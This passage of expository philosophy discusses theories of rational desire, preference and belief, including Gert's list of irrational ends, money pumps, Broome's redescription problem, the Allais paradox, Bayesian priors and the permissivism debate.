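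In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked more generally why improved desires should have more authority than the ones we have. We trust measurements more when they are taken in good conditions, because those conditions help people detect a fact that was already there. If our desires create our reasons instead of detecting them, the case for improving them first is less clear. Sobel answers that an informed desire is more fully a desire for the thing as it really is; the man with the glass, for example, has no such desire for petrol.

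Sobel's answer gives subjectivists a good reason to correct factual mistakes without judging final ends, but no reason to add whatever further improvements would remove ends they find absurd. If Smith is right that full rationality would lead everyone to the same desires, people's reasons no longer vary with what they happen to want. If he is wrong, a well-informed and unified Caligula may still have a reason to torture people.

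### Gert's list

The American philosopher Bernard Gert thought that we should start from the things that are irrational to want. In *Morality: Its Nature and Justification* (1998), he argued that it is irrational to want any of the following for oneself without an adequate reason:

- death
- pain
- disability
- loss of freedom
- loss of pleasure

An adequate reason is typically a belief that one's act will prevent another harm on the list, or bring some good, for oneself or someone else. A patient can rationally choose a painful operation to avoid dying, and a parent can rationally die to save a child. The benefit has to be large enough to compensate for the harm, so accepting total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness would be irrational.

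Fewer ends count as irrational on Gert's list than one might expect. Wanting a saucer of mud, counting grass and turning on radios aren't on it, so they are merely strange. Choosing the Tuesday operation is irrational on Gert's account, and so is staying in the burning hotel for no reason. Caligula isn't irrational as long as he harms only people he doesn't care about, though Gert would call him immoral. This matches Street's separation of morality from what a person has reason to do overall, but only for harm to others.

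Gert doesn't derive the list from a deeper principle. He relies on the agreement of people who count as rational, which leaves him open to the complaint about intuitions. The loss of pleasure is the most doubtful item. Suppose a hermit gives up every comfort because he finds a bare life fitting, and expects no benefit to himself or anyone else. Gert has to call him irrational or find an adequate reason for his choice, and people who are sure about agony may hesitate over the hermit. However, the list needn't be complete or beyond dispute to count against instrumentalism, since one correct item would be enough.

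### Criticism and advice

Suppose Parfit's hedonist asks a surgeon whether to have an agonising operation on Tuesday or a slightly uncomfortable one on Wednesday. Under the Desire-Based Theory, the surgeon should recommend Tuesday, because the man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and cares a little about discomfort on Wednesday. Brandt's test leads to the same advice if the man's indifference survives it. Sobel would recommend Wednesday because, on Tuesday, the man will want the pain to stop. Gert would also recommend Wednesday, because the man has no reason to accept the greater pain.

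A surgeon who recommended operating on Tuesday would serve the man's present ends, but few of us would want that surgeon. We expect an adviser to warn us about what we will mind later, even if we don't care about it now. Instrumentalists can make room for such warnings by adopting something like Sobel's rule. But they can't tell the man he is wrong not to care unless they accept a standard that applies to him whatever he cares about today.

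Instrumentalism has an advantage when the adviser is the one with peculiar ideas. Wingrave's father thought any sensible young man in the family would want to be a soldier. If people could judge others' final ends as freely as they judge a route to Memphis, many would treat their own tastes as requirements of reason. The same worry arises when a court decides whether a patient may refuse treatment. A short list like Gert's reduces the danger, since it would let Wingrave refuse a military career and the parsley enthusiast pursue his rocket.

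The loss is greatest for someone who is deliberating and doesn't yet know what to want. A student may understand what life would be like as a musician and as a doctor, and still ask which is more worth wanting. On the Desire-Based Theory, thinking about her ultimate ends means finding out which desires she has and how strong they are. This may help if her parents' wishes have kept her from noticing her own, but it doesn't help much if she has no settled preference. Parfit held that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having our desires. If he is right, the student should be thinking about music and medicine rather than about her own desires.

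## Formal theories of preference and what they rule out

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how a person should choose, given what she wants and believes. Decision theorists take her preferences as given and ask only whether they are consistent, so the theory won't help a student decide whether music is more worth wanting than medicine. Most economists likewise call a person rational if her preferences are consistent. Even Parfit's hedonist, who prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday, can be rational in this sense, as long as he always has that preference.

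Under formal theories of preference, an agent can have any ends but is irrational if her preferences conflict. John Broome has argued, however, that any preferences can be interpreted as consistent unless we first decide what it is rational to care about.

### Three axioms

Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2018), in *Rationality in Economics*, set out the standard definition. Where there is no risk, a person is rational if her preferences satisfy two axioms:

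- **Completeness:** Given any two options, she considers at least one of them to be at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** If she considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she considers A at least as good as C.

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, considering each at least as good as the other, but it rules out having no view on how they compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms.

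If someone's preferences among a finite number of options satisfy both axioms, we can give each option a number so that she prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. These numbers are her utilities. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 7 and 0. "Maximising utility" in this sense only means choosing what one ranks highest, so both selfish and unselfish people can do it.

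Risky choices require a third axiom, independence. If you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For example, if you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, you should prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. If you end up in Amsterdam, it makes no difference which toss you chose. Together with some more technical axioms, independence implies that you choose as if you were maximising expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

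Dhami and al-Nowaihi point out that someone whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive doesn't violate any law of logic. A critic who calls her irrational therefore has to explain what she is doing wrong.

### The money pump

The usual explanation is that intransitive preferences can cost you money. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, illustrates transitivity with a man called John, who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli. Suppose John also prefers cannoli to tiramisu, and that he has a tiramisu in front of him. A trader can then make him three offers:

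1. John pays ten cents to swap the tiramisu for cannoli.
2. He pays ten cents to swap the cannoli for panna cotta.
3. He pays ten cents to swap the panna cotta for tiramisu.

John now has the dessert he started with and thirty cents less. At every step he preferred what he was getting, yet he is worse off by his own standards, since he would rather still have the thirty cents. The trader can repeat the offers until John runs out of money.

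John could escape by noticing the pattern and refusing to trade, and few people ever meet such a trader. But even without one, if a waiter offers John all three desserts, he will prefer another to whichever one he picks, so he can't use his preferences to decide what to order. Transitivity is therefore useful to someone who is deliberating, and we can see this without judging John's taste in desserts.

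### What choices reveal

Economists can observe what people buy but usually not what they want, so revealed preference theory starts from purchases. If a man buys tea when he could have had coffee for the same money, he reveals a preference for tea. Some economists go further and define preferring one thing to another as being disposed to choose it over the other. Completeness then holds automatically if people must choose something.

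Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, says this definition "will do for donkeys, but not for people". In an old story, a donkey halfway between two equally good bales of hay can't choose between them and starves. A person would just take one, and by this definition she would then prefer it, even though she was indifferent. Broome thinks economists can easily fix this. He objects more strongly when they infer that someone is better off with a thing from the fact that she prefers it. For example, he prefers to brush his teeth thoroughly because he thinks it is good for them, but his dentist has hinted that it is wearing them out.

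Amartya Sen made a related complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977). If we define people's interests by what they choose, almost anyone who chooses consistently counts as maximising his own interest. A man who gives his savings to famine relief then seems as self-interested as one who spends them on a boat. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy when the thought of hungry people makes you miserable, so helping them also makes you feel better. Commitment is helping because you think it would be wrong not to, even though it leaves you worse off. Someone who looks only at your choices can't tell which motive you had.

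Mises considered all action rational, but a revealed preference theorist can still fault someone who chooses tea over coffee today and coffee over tea tomorrow, if nothing else has changed. In 1993, Sen questioned even that. He argued that choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other by themselves. We can judge whether they are consistent only if we know what the person was trying to do.

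*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two of Sen's examples. In one, a woman has first pick from a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, and takes the medium one. When the plate holds only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. This breaks a condition even more basic than transitivity, that if you choose something from a set, you should still choose it from any smaller part of that set that contains it. She was being polite and leaving the largest slice for someone else, though she would have chosen badly both times if she had wanted as much cake as possible.

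In the other example, a woman would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away. When the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away, because she has learned something about her host from the extra option.

We could defend the polite woman by describing each slice together with what it leaves for the other person. A medium slice that leaves a large one is then a different option from a medium slice that leaves a small one. But the two plates now have no options in common, so neither set contains the other, and the condition holds no matter what she chooses.

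### Maurice stays at home

Broome (1993) asked in *Can a Humean be moderate?* what happens if we allow this kind of redescription freely. He was arguing against moderate Humeans, who hold that no preference is irrational in itself but that a person's preferences must be consistent. An extreme Humean would allow any pattern of preferences.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, whose preferences Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. (Turning them down for Rome would only be cultured.) His preferences therefore go round in a circle:

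home > Rome > mountaineering > home

He doesn't seem irrational, though, since he has a sensible explanation for each preference. We can take account of it by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome involves no cowardice, but staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering does. His preferences then form a straight line:

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

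On this description, Maurice never put the same outcome in two places. The trouble is that we can do the same for anyone. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. Herb likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. So we split "Fiat" into two outcomes, and his preferences form a line as well:

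Fiat instead of Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat instead of Volkswagen

If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can always split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", whatever the person's feelings. Any cycle can be removed this way, so transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

He suggested two ways to stop it. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people split outcomes as they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. If Herb must be indifferent between the two kinds of Fiat purchase, he can't rank one at the top of his list and the other at the bottom, so he is irrational after all. Maurice is still rational if cowardice is a good enough reason to prefer one way of staying at home to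 another.

Either limit requires us to judge what people care about. If we say that cowardice can rationally matter to Maurice but the rejected alternative can't rationally matter to Herb, we are saying that some preferences are irrational in themselves. A rule that required indifference between equal pains on different days of the week would also make Parfit's hedonist irrational. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". The axioms rule out preferences only if we limit which differences may matter, and they are then no longer only about consistency.

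### Allais and regret

The same problem affects independence. In 1953 the French economist Allais described two choices between lotteries, with prizes in millions of francs. We can picture them as draws from an urn that holds 100 numbered balls:

| Ball | Lottery 1A | Lottery 1B | Lottery 2A | Lottery 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12–100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

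Allais thought it reasonable to choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. With 1A you are certain of 100 million, and it seems foolish to risk that for a chance at more. With either 2A or 2B you will probably win nothing, so you may as well accept a 10 percent chance of winning instead of 11 percent if the prize is five times as large.

No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Write u(100) for the utility of winning 100 million, and so on. Choosing 1A over 1B requires

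u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing 2B over 2A requires

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which is the exact opposite. The table shows why. Balls 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever lottery you choose from a pair, and on the other eleven balls 1A is identical to 2A and 1B to 2B. (Baccelli and Mongin warn that the urn strictly tests a neighbouring axiom, the sure-thing principle, which is about prizes that depend on events. Allais's original lotteries had only prizes and probabilities, and they break independence.)

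Defenders of Allais's choices often appeal to regret. If you choose 1B and win nothing, you know that you could have had 100 million for certain. That is worse than winning nothing after choosing 2B, when you would probably have won nothing either way. So they split "nothing" into two outcomes, "nothing, with regret" and plain "nothing".

Suppose that plain nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million has a utility of 10, and 500 million has a utility of 12. Lottery 1A is then worth 10 and 1B is worth 10.1, so you should choose 1B. But if nothing with regret has a utility of –20, 1B is worth only 9.9, and you should choose 1A. Lottery 2B is still worth 1.2 and 2A only 1.1, so both of Allais's choices now maximise expected utility.

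Someone who expects to feel regret has good reason to take it into account, but the same defence would work just as well for the opposite choices. If Allais had favoured 1B and 2A, we could have said that a certain prize is dull and lowered the utility of 1A. When Baccelli and Mongin worked out the defence more fully using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they could either keep independence or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

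Leonard Savage, who made the sure-thing principle part of his own theory, violated it when he first saw Allais's problem. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden write in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself he had made an error. He could instead have kept his choices and described the prizes in more detail. The axioms don't determine which response a person should choose, because both satisfy them.

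Briggs (2015) argues that people who break the sure-thing principle, as in Allais's example, can end up with a plan that turns out worse than some alternative whatever happens. Suppose a woman with a ticket for 2A pays a small fee to exchange it for 2B. Someone then draws a ball and tells her only that its number is 11 or lower. She now has ten chances in eleven of winning 500 million, but she likes certainty, so she pays another fee to swap this for a certain 100 million. She ends up with the prize from 2A, less two fees. If the ball had been higher than 11, she would have won nothing and lost the first fee. Whichever ball came up, she would have done better to keep her original ticket.

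Like John, she could avoid the loss by planning ahead. She might also say that a guaranteed 100 million after the draw is a different outcome from 100 million won by luck, in which case she never really swapped back. We can't say she lost money for nothing unless we decide that only the money matters to her.

### Limits from the agent's own concerns

A moderate Humean might accept that redescription needs a limit but let the agent supply it. Mamou thinks decision theorists already do this. They assume that the description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about. If you bet on the colour of a ball and also enjoy looking at red balls, the enjoyment belongs in the description from the start. Maurice can say either that only home, Rome and mountaineering matter to him, in which case his preferences are intransitive, or that cowardice matters too, in which case they aren't, but he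 can't say both.

Mamou concludes that Broome's question is about how to describe a decision and belongs to a separate theory. Moderate Humeans would then need to defend only their claim about what is rational *given* a description. This stops people from changing the description whenever a critic points out a mistake. It doesn't help with someone who has strange concerns from the start, and it leaves open whether the separate theory would have to judge those concerns.

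In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. The numbers are the same in both versions, so these preferences look inconsistent. Mamou points out that they are inconsistent only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome for the person choosing.

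James Dreier proposed a stricter test in 1996. Once we split "home" in two, Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity he should also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative, but he can imagine it. His preferences are transitive if he would stay at home once we took the cowardice away, but not if he would still choose the mountains. Dreier would also call Maurice irrational if he had never noticed the circle, or had noticed it but didn't care how the options were related.

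Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer. A woman called Mauricette has the same circle of preferences as Maurice, but she loves skiing and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home under any description. She dislikes going to Rome when she could have stayed at home, because it makes her homesick. She fails Maurice's test, although her preferences make sense. This seems easy to fix by splitting "Rome" instead of "home" and asking whether she would choose Rome over home if she didn't get homesick. Mamou thinks such checks would soon become too demanding, but most people have only a few concerns of this kind.

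Filipović objects, more seriously, that any limit based on the agent's own concerns will be too permissive. Someone who ranks an option high in one comparison and low in another usually has some reason for doing so, and the same reason lets him treat it as two different options. Herb, for example, might pass Dreier's test, because he may well prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen when he imagines the choice.

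That isn't quite fair to the moderate Humean, because Filipović also says that Herb's *only* objective is a higher return. If so, it shouldn't matter to Herb which shares he turned down, and we can criticise him for choosing as though it did. We lose this criticism only if Herb cares about the pairing for its own sake, as a man might care about turning on radios. With limits based on the agent's concerns, people can therefore break transitivity, but only by being careless or confused about what they want. This is a subjective-input view, with the differences that matter to each person as the input.

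Broome's limits would exclude more, but they are hard to apply. Filipović changes the example so that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. It isn't clear whether feeling silly should count. If it does, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairings shouldn't count too. But if we exclude the feeling, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that plainly matters to him. Broome's answer depends on whether the feeling makes the outcome better or worse, and people who disagree about Maurice will probably disagree about that too.

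Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity isn't a requirement in every area of life. It might apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This is sensible in both cases, but we would still have to explain why investments are different. The natural explanation is that investors should care only about returns, which is again a claim about what it is rational to care about.

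Unlimited redescription has the same drawback as Mises's definition. It helps us interpret Maurice, but if redescribing the options can make any choice consistent, a friend advising Herb has no reason to recommend one share over another.

### Tests on real choices

Once we fix the options, people often break the axioms. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear for $9. The next week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys one apple and four pears, again for $9. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $6. Her first purchase reveals that she prefers the basket with more apples, and her second reveals the opposite.

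Economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference to test whether a person's choices are consistent. If her choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes one basket of goods at least as much as another, she should never buy the second when the first would have cost less. Sydney Afriat's theorem shows that choices obey this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could explain them all (cited in Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*).

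We can score how consistent someone's choices are from 0 to 1 by finding the largest fraction of her budgets at which the contradictions disappear. Our shopper scores about 0.67, because we would have to cut her $9 budgets to $6 before the other basket was no longer a cheaper option. Another measure, based on the idea of a money pump, is how much a trader could make from her contradictions. Here the trader could make $3 on each basket, a third of what she spent.

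In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied the test to 154 people in an earlier experiment. Each person repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three possible states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. The prices changed between rounds.

Of the 154 people, 20 (13.0 percent) never broke the generalised axiom, and nobody satisfied all the conditions for maximising expected utility with equal probabilities. But most departures from the axiom were small. On a stricter test, which also required people to respect the known odds and treat the two uncertain states alike, 68.2 percent scored above 0.9. A person's score on the basic test can't be lower than their score on the stricter one, so at least 68.2 percent wasted no more than about a tenth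 of their budget through inconsistency. For expected utility, 28.6 percent scored above 0.9.

So consistency is a demanding standard when the options are lists of payoffs in tokens, because the economists have decided that only the tokens matter. If a participant insisted that a token bought at a low price is different from one bought at a high price, her contradictions would disappear, as Herb's did. The economists can reasonably ignore this possibility in a laboratory, where few people care about tokens for their own sake.

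In a supermarket, it is less clear which differences between purchases to ignore. Chen and colleagues studied 1,055 shoppers in southern China, using two years of their meat and vegetable purchases and 22 investment choices each made in an experiment. Shoppers who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket. In another experiment, with 302 shoppers, people's consistency scores for choices about risk, sharing money and food were moderately related, so the experimental scores do measure something. But consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Someone who wants stew in January and salad in July may break the axiom if meat is more expensive in winter, unless we count winter meat and summer meat as different goods.

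## Formal and philosophical theories of belief

Decision theorists take a person's wants as given and criticise only inconsistencies among them. Subjective Bayesians are nearly as lenient about beliefs, since they leave people free to choose their starting probabilities. This leniency is less obviously justified for beliefs, because an opinion about a coin, unlike a taste in desserts, can be false.

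### Bets and degrees of belief

*Probabilism*, a set of lecture notes, explains the classical way to measure a person's degree of belief, or how sure they are of something. A bet might pay £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If you would pay at most 60p for it, your degree of belief in rain is 0.6.

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, used bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a woman believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't. She has then spent £1.20 and will get back £1 whatever the weather. Her degrees of belief should have added up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial do. She is valuing a certain £1 at £1.20, and that inconsistency matters more than the lost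 20p.

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that logical relations between evidence and conclusions fix the one right degree of belief. Frank Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive any such relations. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who independently reached a theory similar to Ramsey's, wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that there are no probabilities apart from people's degrees of belief.

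If no starting point is the right one, the theory has to constrain what people do next. Suppose someone has a degree of belief P(H) in a hypothesis H, called her prior, and then learns some evidence E. Her new degree of belief should be

P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E),

where P(E | H) is how strongly she expected the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how strongly she expected it overall. A hypothesis gains support when it made the evidence more likely than it otherwise seemed. Bayesians call this rule conditionalisation.

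### Two people and a coin

Suppose Rosa and Tom want to estimate a coin's chance of landing heads. Rosa considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely, a prior that statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Tom strongly suspects the coin nearly always lands tails, and his prior is Beta(1,99). For a prior of Beta(a,b), the estimate after h heads in n tosses is (a + h)/(a + b + n), so a prior works rather like a record of imaginary earlier tosses.

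| | Rosa | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any tosses | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 71/102 ≈ 0.70 | 71/200 ≈ 0.36 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 | 7,001/10,002 ≈ 0.70 | 7,001/10,100 ≈ 0.69 |

Rosa and Tom watch the same coin and revise their opinions without error, but they start with different priors. After 100 tosses, Rosa expects the next one to be heads and Tom expects tails. After 10,000 tosses, they almost agree. This example illustrates a subjective-input view, in which the priors are the inputs. Tom can rationally give heads a probability of 0.36 after 100 tosses, but if he gave it 0.2, he would break the rule for revising opinions, which applies to Rosa as well.

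Sometimes evidence hardly changes people's beliefs. Suppose the man who prays to win the lottery is 90 percent sure that prayer gives him a one in 1,000 chance in each weekly draw, and knows that his chance is otherwise negligible. He prays and loses 1,000 times, which takes about nineteen years. If he was right about prayer, he had about a 37 percent chance of losing every time, and if he was wrong, he was almost certain to. His confidence should therefore fall to about 77 percent. A subjective Bayesian can't fault him for still believing, but could fault him if the losses had made him more confident.

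### Priors that never meet

Nina is certain that the coin doesn't favour heads. She considers every chance of heads from 0 to 0.5 equally likely and gives no weight to anything higher. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, her estimate is just under 0.5, and no further tosses will take it past 0.5. Conditionalisation multiplies each prior by another number, so a chance that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight.

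Many Bayesians therefore advise people not to rule out open possibilities. That advice doesn't help with Max, who rules out no run of tosses but expects tails more strongly the more heads he has seen. His degree of belief that the next toss will be heads is (tails so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). After 70 heads in 100 tosses it is 31/102, or about 0.30, and after 7,000 in 10,000 it is still about 0.30. Max has probably lost a lot of money by then, but his opinions obey the rules of probability throughout, and no bookmaker could have guaranteed the loss in advance. Boghossian objected to MacFarlane that free starting points could make even crazy beliefs count as justified, and Max seems to be an example.

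Subjective Bayesians often answer such worries by citing convergence theorems. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known one in 1962. It shows that if two people receive the same endless stream of evidence, both conditionalise on it, and agree at the start about which outcomes have zero probability, then each is certain that their predictions will eventually become arbitrarily close. Rosa and Tom meet these conditions, but Rosa and Max don't. Max's prior makes him certain that the proportion of heads will settle at exactly one half, whereas Rosa gives that value zero probability because she spreads her opinion evenly over infinitely many values.

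Even when the conditions hold, agreement may take longer than anyone has, since a jury, for example, hears only one trial. Each person's certainty that they will approach the truth also depends on their own beliefs. Nina is certain that her estimate will approach the coin's true chance because she is certain that this chance isn't above 0.5.

The usual proofs also assume countable additivity, a rule about infinite lists of possibilities. Suppose someone is going to pick a whole number, and you think no number is likelier than any other. You then have to give each number zero probability, although you are certain one of them will come up. Countable additivity forbids this opinion, because infinitely many zeros don't add up to 1. Howson (2008), in *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, explains that de Finetti rejected the rule because he thought it went beyond what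 consistency requires. So subjectivists who rely on these theorems have to assume a rule that de Finetti, one of the founders of subjectivism, wouldn't impose.

Ramsey thought that reasoning well takes more than consistency. He called the logic of consistency the "lesser logic" and distinguished it from a larger logic, concerned with which habits of thought lead people to the truth. In one of his examples, a man judges yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. Ramsey thought the man's best degree of belief that any given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is roughly the proportion of them that really are. By this standard we can criticise Max, since his habit serves him badly with this coin and most others, but the standard no longer depends only on Max.

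### Foley and the coherent fanatic

Richard Foley also lets people start from the views they already hold. Under his test, a belief is rational if it would survive reflection by the believer's own deepest standards. The aim of that reflection is to have true beliefs and avoid false ones now. A widow who believes that her husband survived a shipwreck may find the belief comforting, but it isn't rational in Foley's sense if she would admit, on reflection, that the evidence is against it.

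The usual objection concerns a coherent fanatic. Suppose a man is convinced that his neighbours are spies. They seem ordinary, but he thinks good spies would take care to seem ordinary, so nothing they do counts against his belief. He has thought about this for years, and more thought only makes him more satisfied with his reasoning, so he passes Foley's test.

Foley answers that rationality doesn't guarantee truth. A woman whose brain is in a vat, where a computer feeds it experiences just like ours, would be wrong about nearly everything in her surroundings, yet she would seem as rational as we are. If she can be rational and mistaken about so much, the spy-hunter's mistakes don't show that he is irrational.

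That answers the complaint that the spy-hunter is wrong, but most people would also say he has poor grounds. The woman in the vat has excellent grounds by almost anyone's standards, since she believes there is a table in front of her because she seems to see one. Foley can reply that people who call the spy-hunter's grounds poor are judging them from the neighbours' perspective. That leaves open whose perspective people need when they use the word "rational".

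The believer's own perspective suits deliberation. When the man is deciding what to think, he can only use standards he accepts, and adopting ones he would reject after careful thought wouldn't help him. It suits advice less well, for the reason Alston gave about investments. If the man warns his daughter about the couple next door, hearing that he would stand by his reasoning doesn't help her. Like Gilboa's test for decisions, Foley's test makes the person the final judge.

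### Whether evidence allows only one answer

Ramsey, de Finetti and Foley all allow two people with the same evidence to disagree rationally. According to the uniqueness thesis, they cannot, because for any body of evidence and any claim there is only one rational attitude to take. Permissivists hold that there is sometimes more than one.

*Permissivism* (Smith, 2023) introduces the dispute with a jury. After weeks of photographs, medical reports and conflicting witnesses, some jurors think the defendant is guilty and others don't, and it seems harsh to call some of them irrational. Alvin Goldman points out that people rarely share all their evidence, since each juror brings a lifetime of other experience. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) doubts that this explains every case. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have read the same books and papers. They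 have had different experiences elsewhere, such as in grocery stores, but if the layout of a grocery store counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we couldn't say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who shops more.

Miriam Schoenfield also thinks that the uniqueness thesis requires more precision than rules of reasoning can supply. If every raven you see is black, at some point it becomes rational to conclude that all ravens are black. The uniqueness thesis implies that this happens at an exact number of ravens, say 28, and it is hard to see how being rational could enable anyone to recognise that number. Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that the one rational opinion can be a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6.

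### White's pills

Roger White started the current dispute in 2005 with an argument about pills. Suppose you know nothing about a trial and take one of two pills at random. One would make you believe the defendant is guilty, and the other that she is innocent. If you remember how you got your belief, you have to admit that it is no more likely to be true than its opposite, and you should give it up.

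Suppose instead that you sit through the trial, convinced that the evidence would make either verdict rational. White argues that you have no more right to your belief than if you had swallowed a pill, because whichever verdict you reach, you have to admit that you could have reasoned just as well to the other.

Schoenfield replies that people form opinions from evidence using epistemic standards, which they take to be good guides to the truth, and that more than one set of standards can be rational. Sally, an atheist, can accept that someone with other standards might rationally weigh the same arguments and believe in God. But she trusts her own standards more, so her atheism doesn't seem arbitrary to her. She has reason to refuse both kinds of pill that White might offer. One kind would change her belief but not her standards, so she might end up believing something her standards count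 against. The other would change her standards too, and she expects the new ones to be worse guides to the truth.

According to Ye (2019), defenders of uniqueness object that this only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards, because Sally still has to explain why she trusts hers. Schoenfield accepts that Sally can't do this without relying on those standards, but adds that defenders of uniqueness can't independently justify their way of weighing evidence either.

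David Christensen's objection, as Julia Smith reports it, is harder to answer. Sally thinks that believers can respond rationally to her evidence and still probably be wrong, while she is probably right. She must then think she has some way of reaching the truth besides responding rationally to evidence. Smith adds that Sally has no way to question her standard if, judged by that standard, it always comes out ahead of its rivals. Schoenfield has explained why Sally's belief doesn't look arbitrary to her, but Foley's spy-hunter could give the same explanation for his own belief.

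Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec avoid this problem by supposing that different methods are equally reliable. They imagine ten people in a room who share all their evidence but reason about it differently. On every question, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is right 90 percent of the time, so each seems entitled to trust their own method, even when it leads them to disagree with the rest.

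If you compare answers with one other person in the room and disagree, one of you must be the odd one out, and you have no reason to think it is the other person. Your confidence should therefore fall from 90 percent to 50 percent. Smith argues from a similar case that both people should suspend judgement once they know they disagree.

Smith has defended unacknowledged permissivism, which allows for this. On this view, two people can hold opposite beliefs on the same evidence and both be rational, but neither can rationally keep their own belief while accepting that the other is just as rational. Someone with different evidence can still recognise that both are rational. So a bystander may be right to say "it's rational for them" about each of two jurors who disagree, but a juror who says it about her opponent puts her own verdict in doubt.

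### More than one option for the same person

Most permissivists think that different people can have different rational responses, but that each person has only one. Some recent papers defend the stronger claim that one person can have several at once.

*A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip, 2025) discusses a well-known pair of examples about a train. In the first, you are in Boston, about to visit friends in Providence, and you ask a stranger whether the train makes all the little stops on the way. Little depends on it, so you may as well believe his answer. In the second, your career depends on reaching one of those stops, so you would want to check. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment would treat these examples like the case of the bank that may be open on Saturdays. Quanbeck and Worsnip suggest instead that the same evidence can permit you either to believe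 the stranger or to suspend judgement, and that practical considerations can settle which you should do. On this account, a person's ends would help determine which attitude they should take, but only among those the evidence permits.

Elizabeth Jackson goes further in *The Case for Epistemic Options* (2026). Suppose an American football team is deciding whether to sign a young quarterback. His statistics are excellent, but he looks hesitant on film when his protection breaks down, and the scouts disagree about his character. Jackson thinks you could rationally believe he will succeed, believe he will fail, or withhold judgement.

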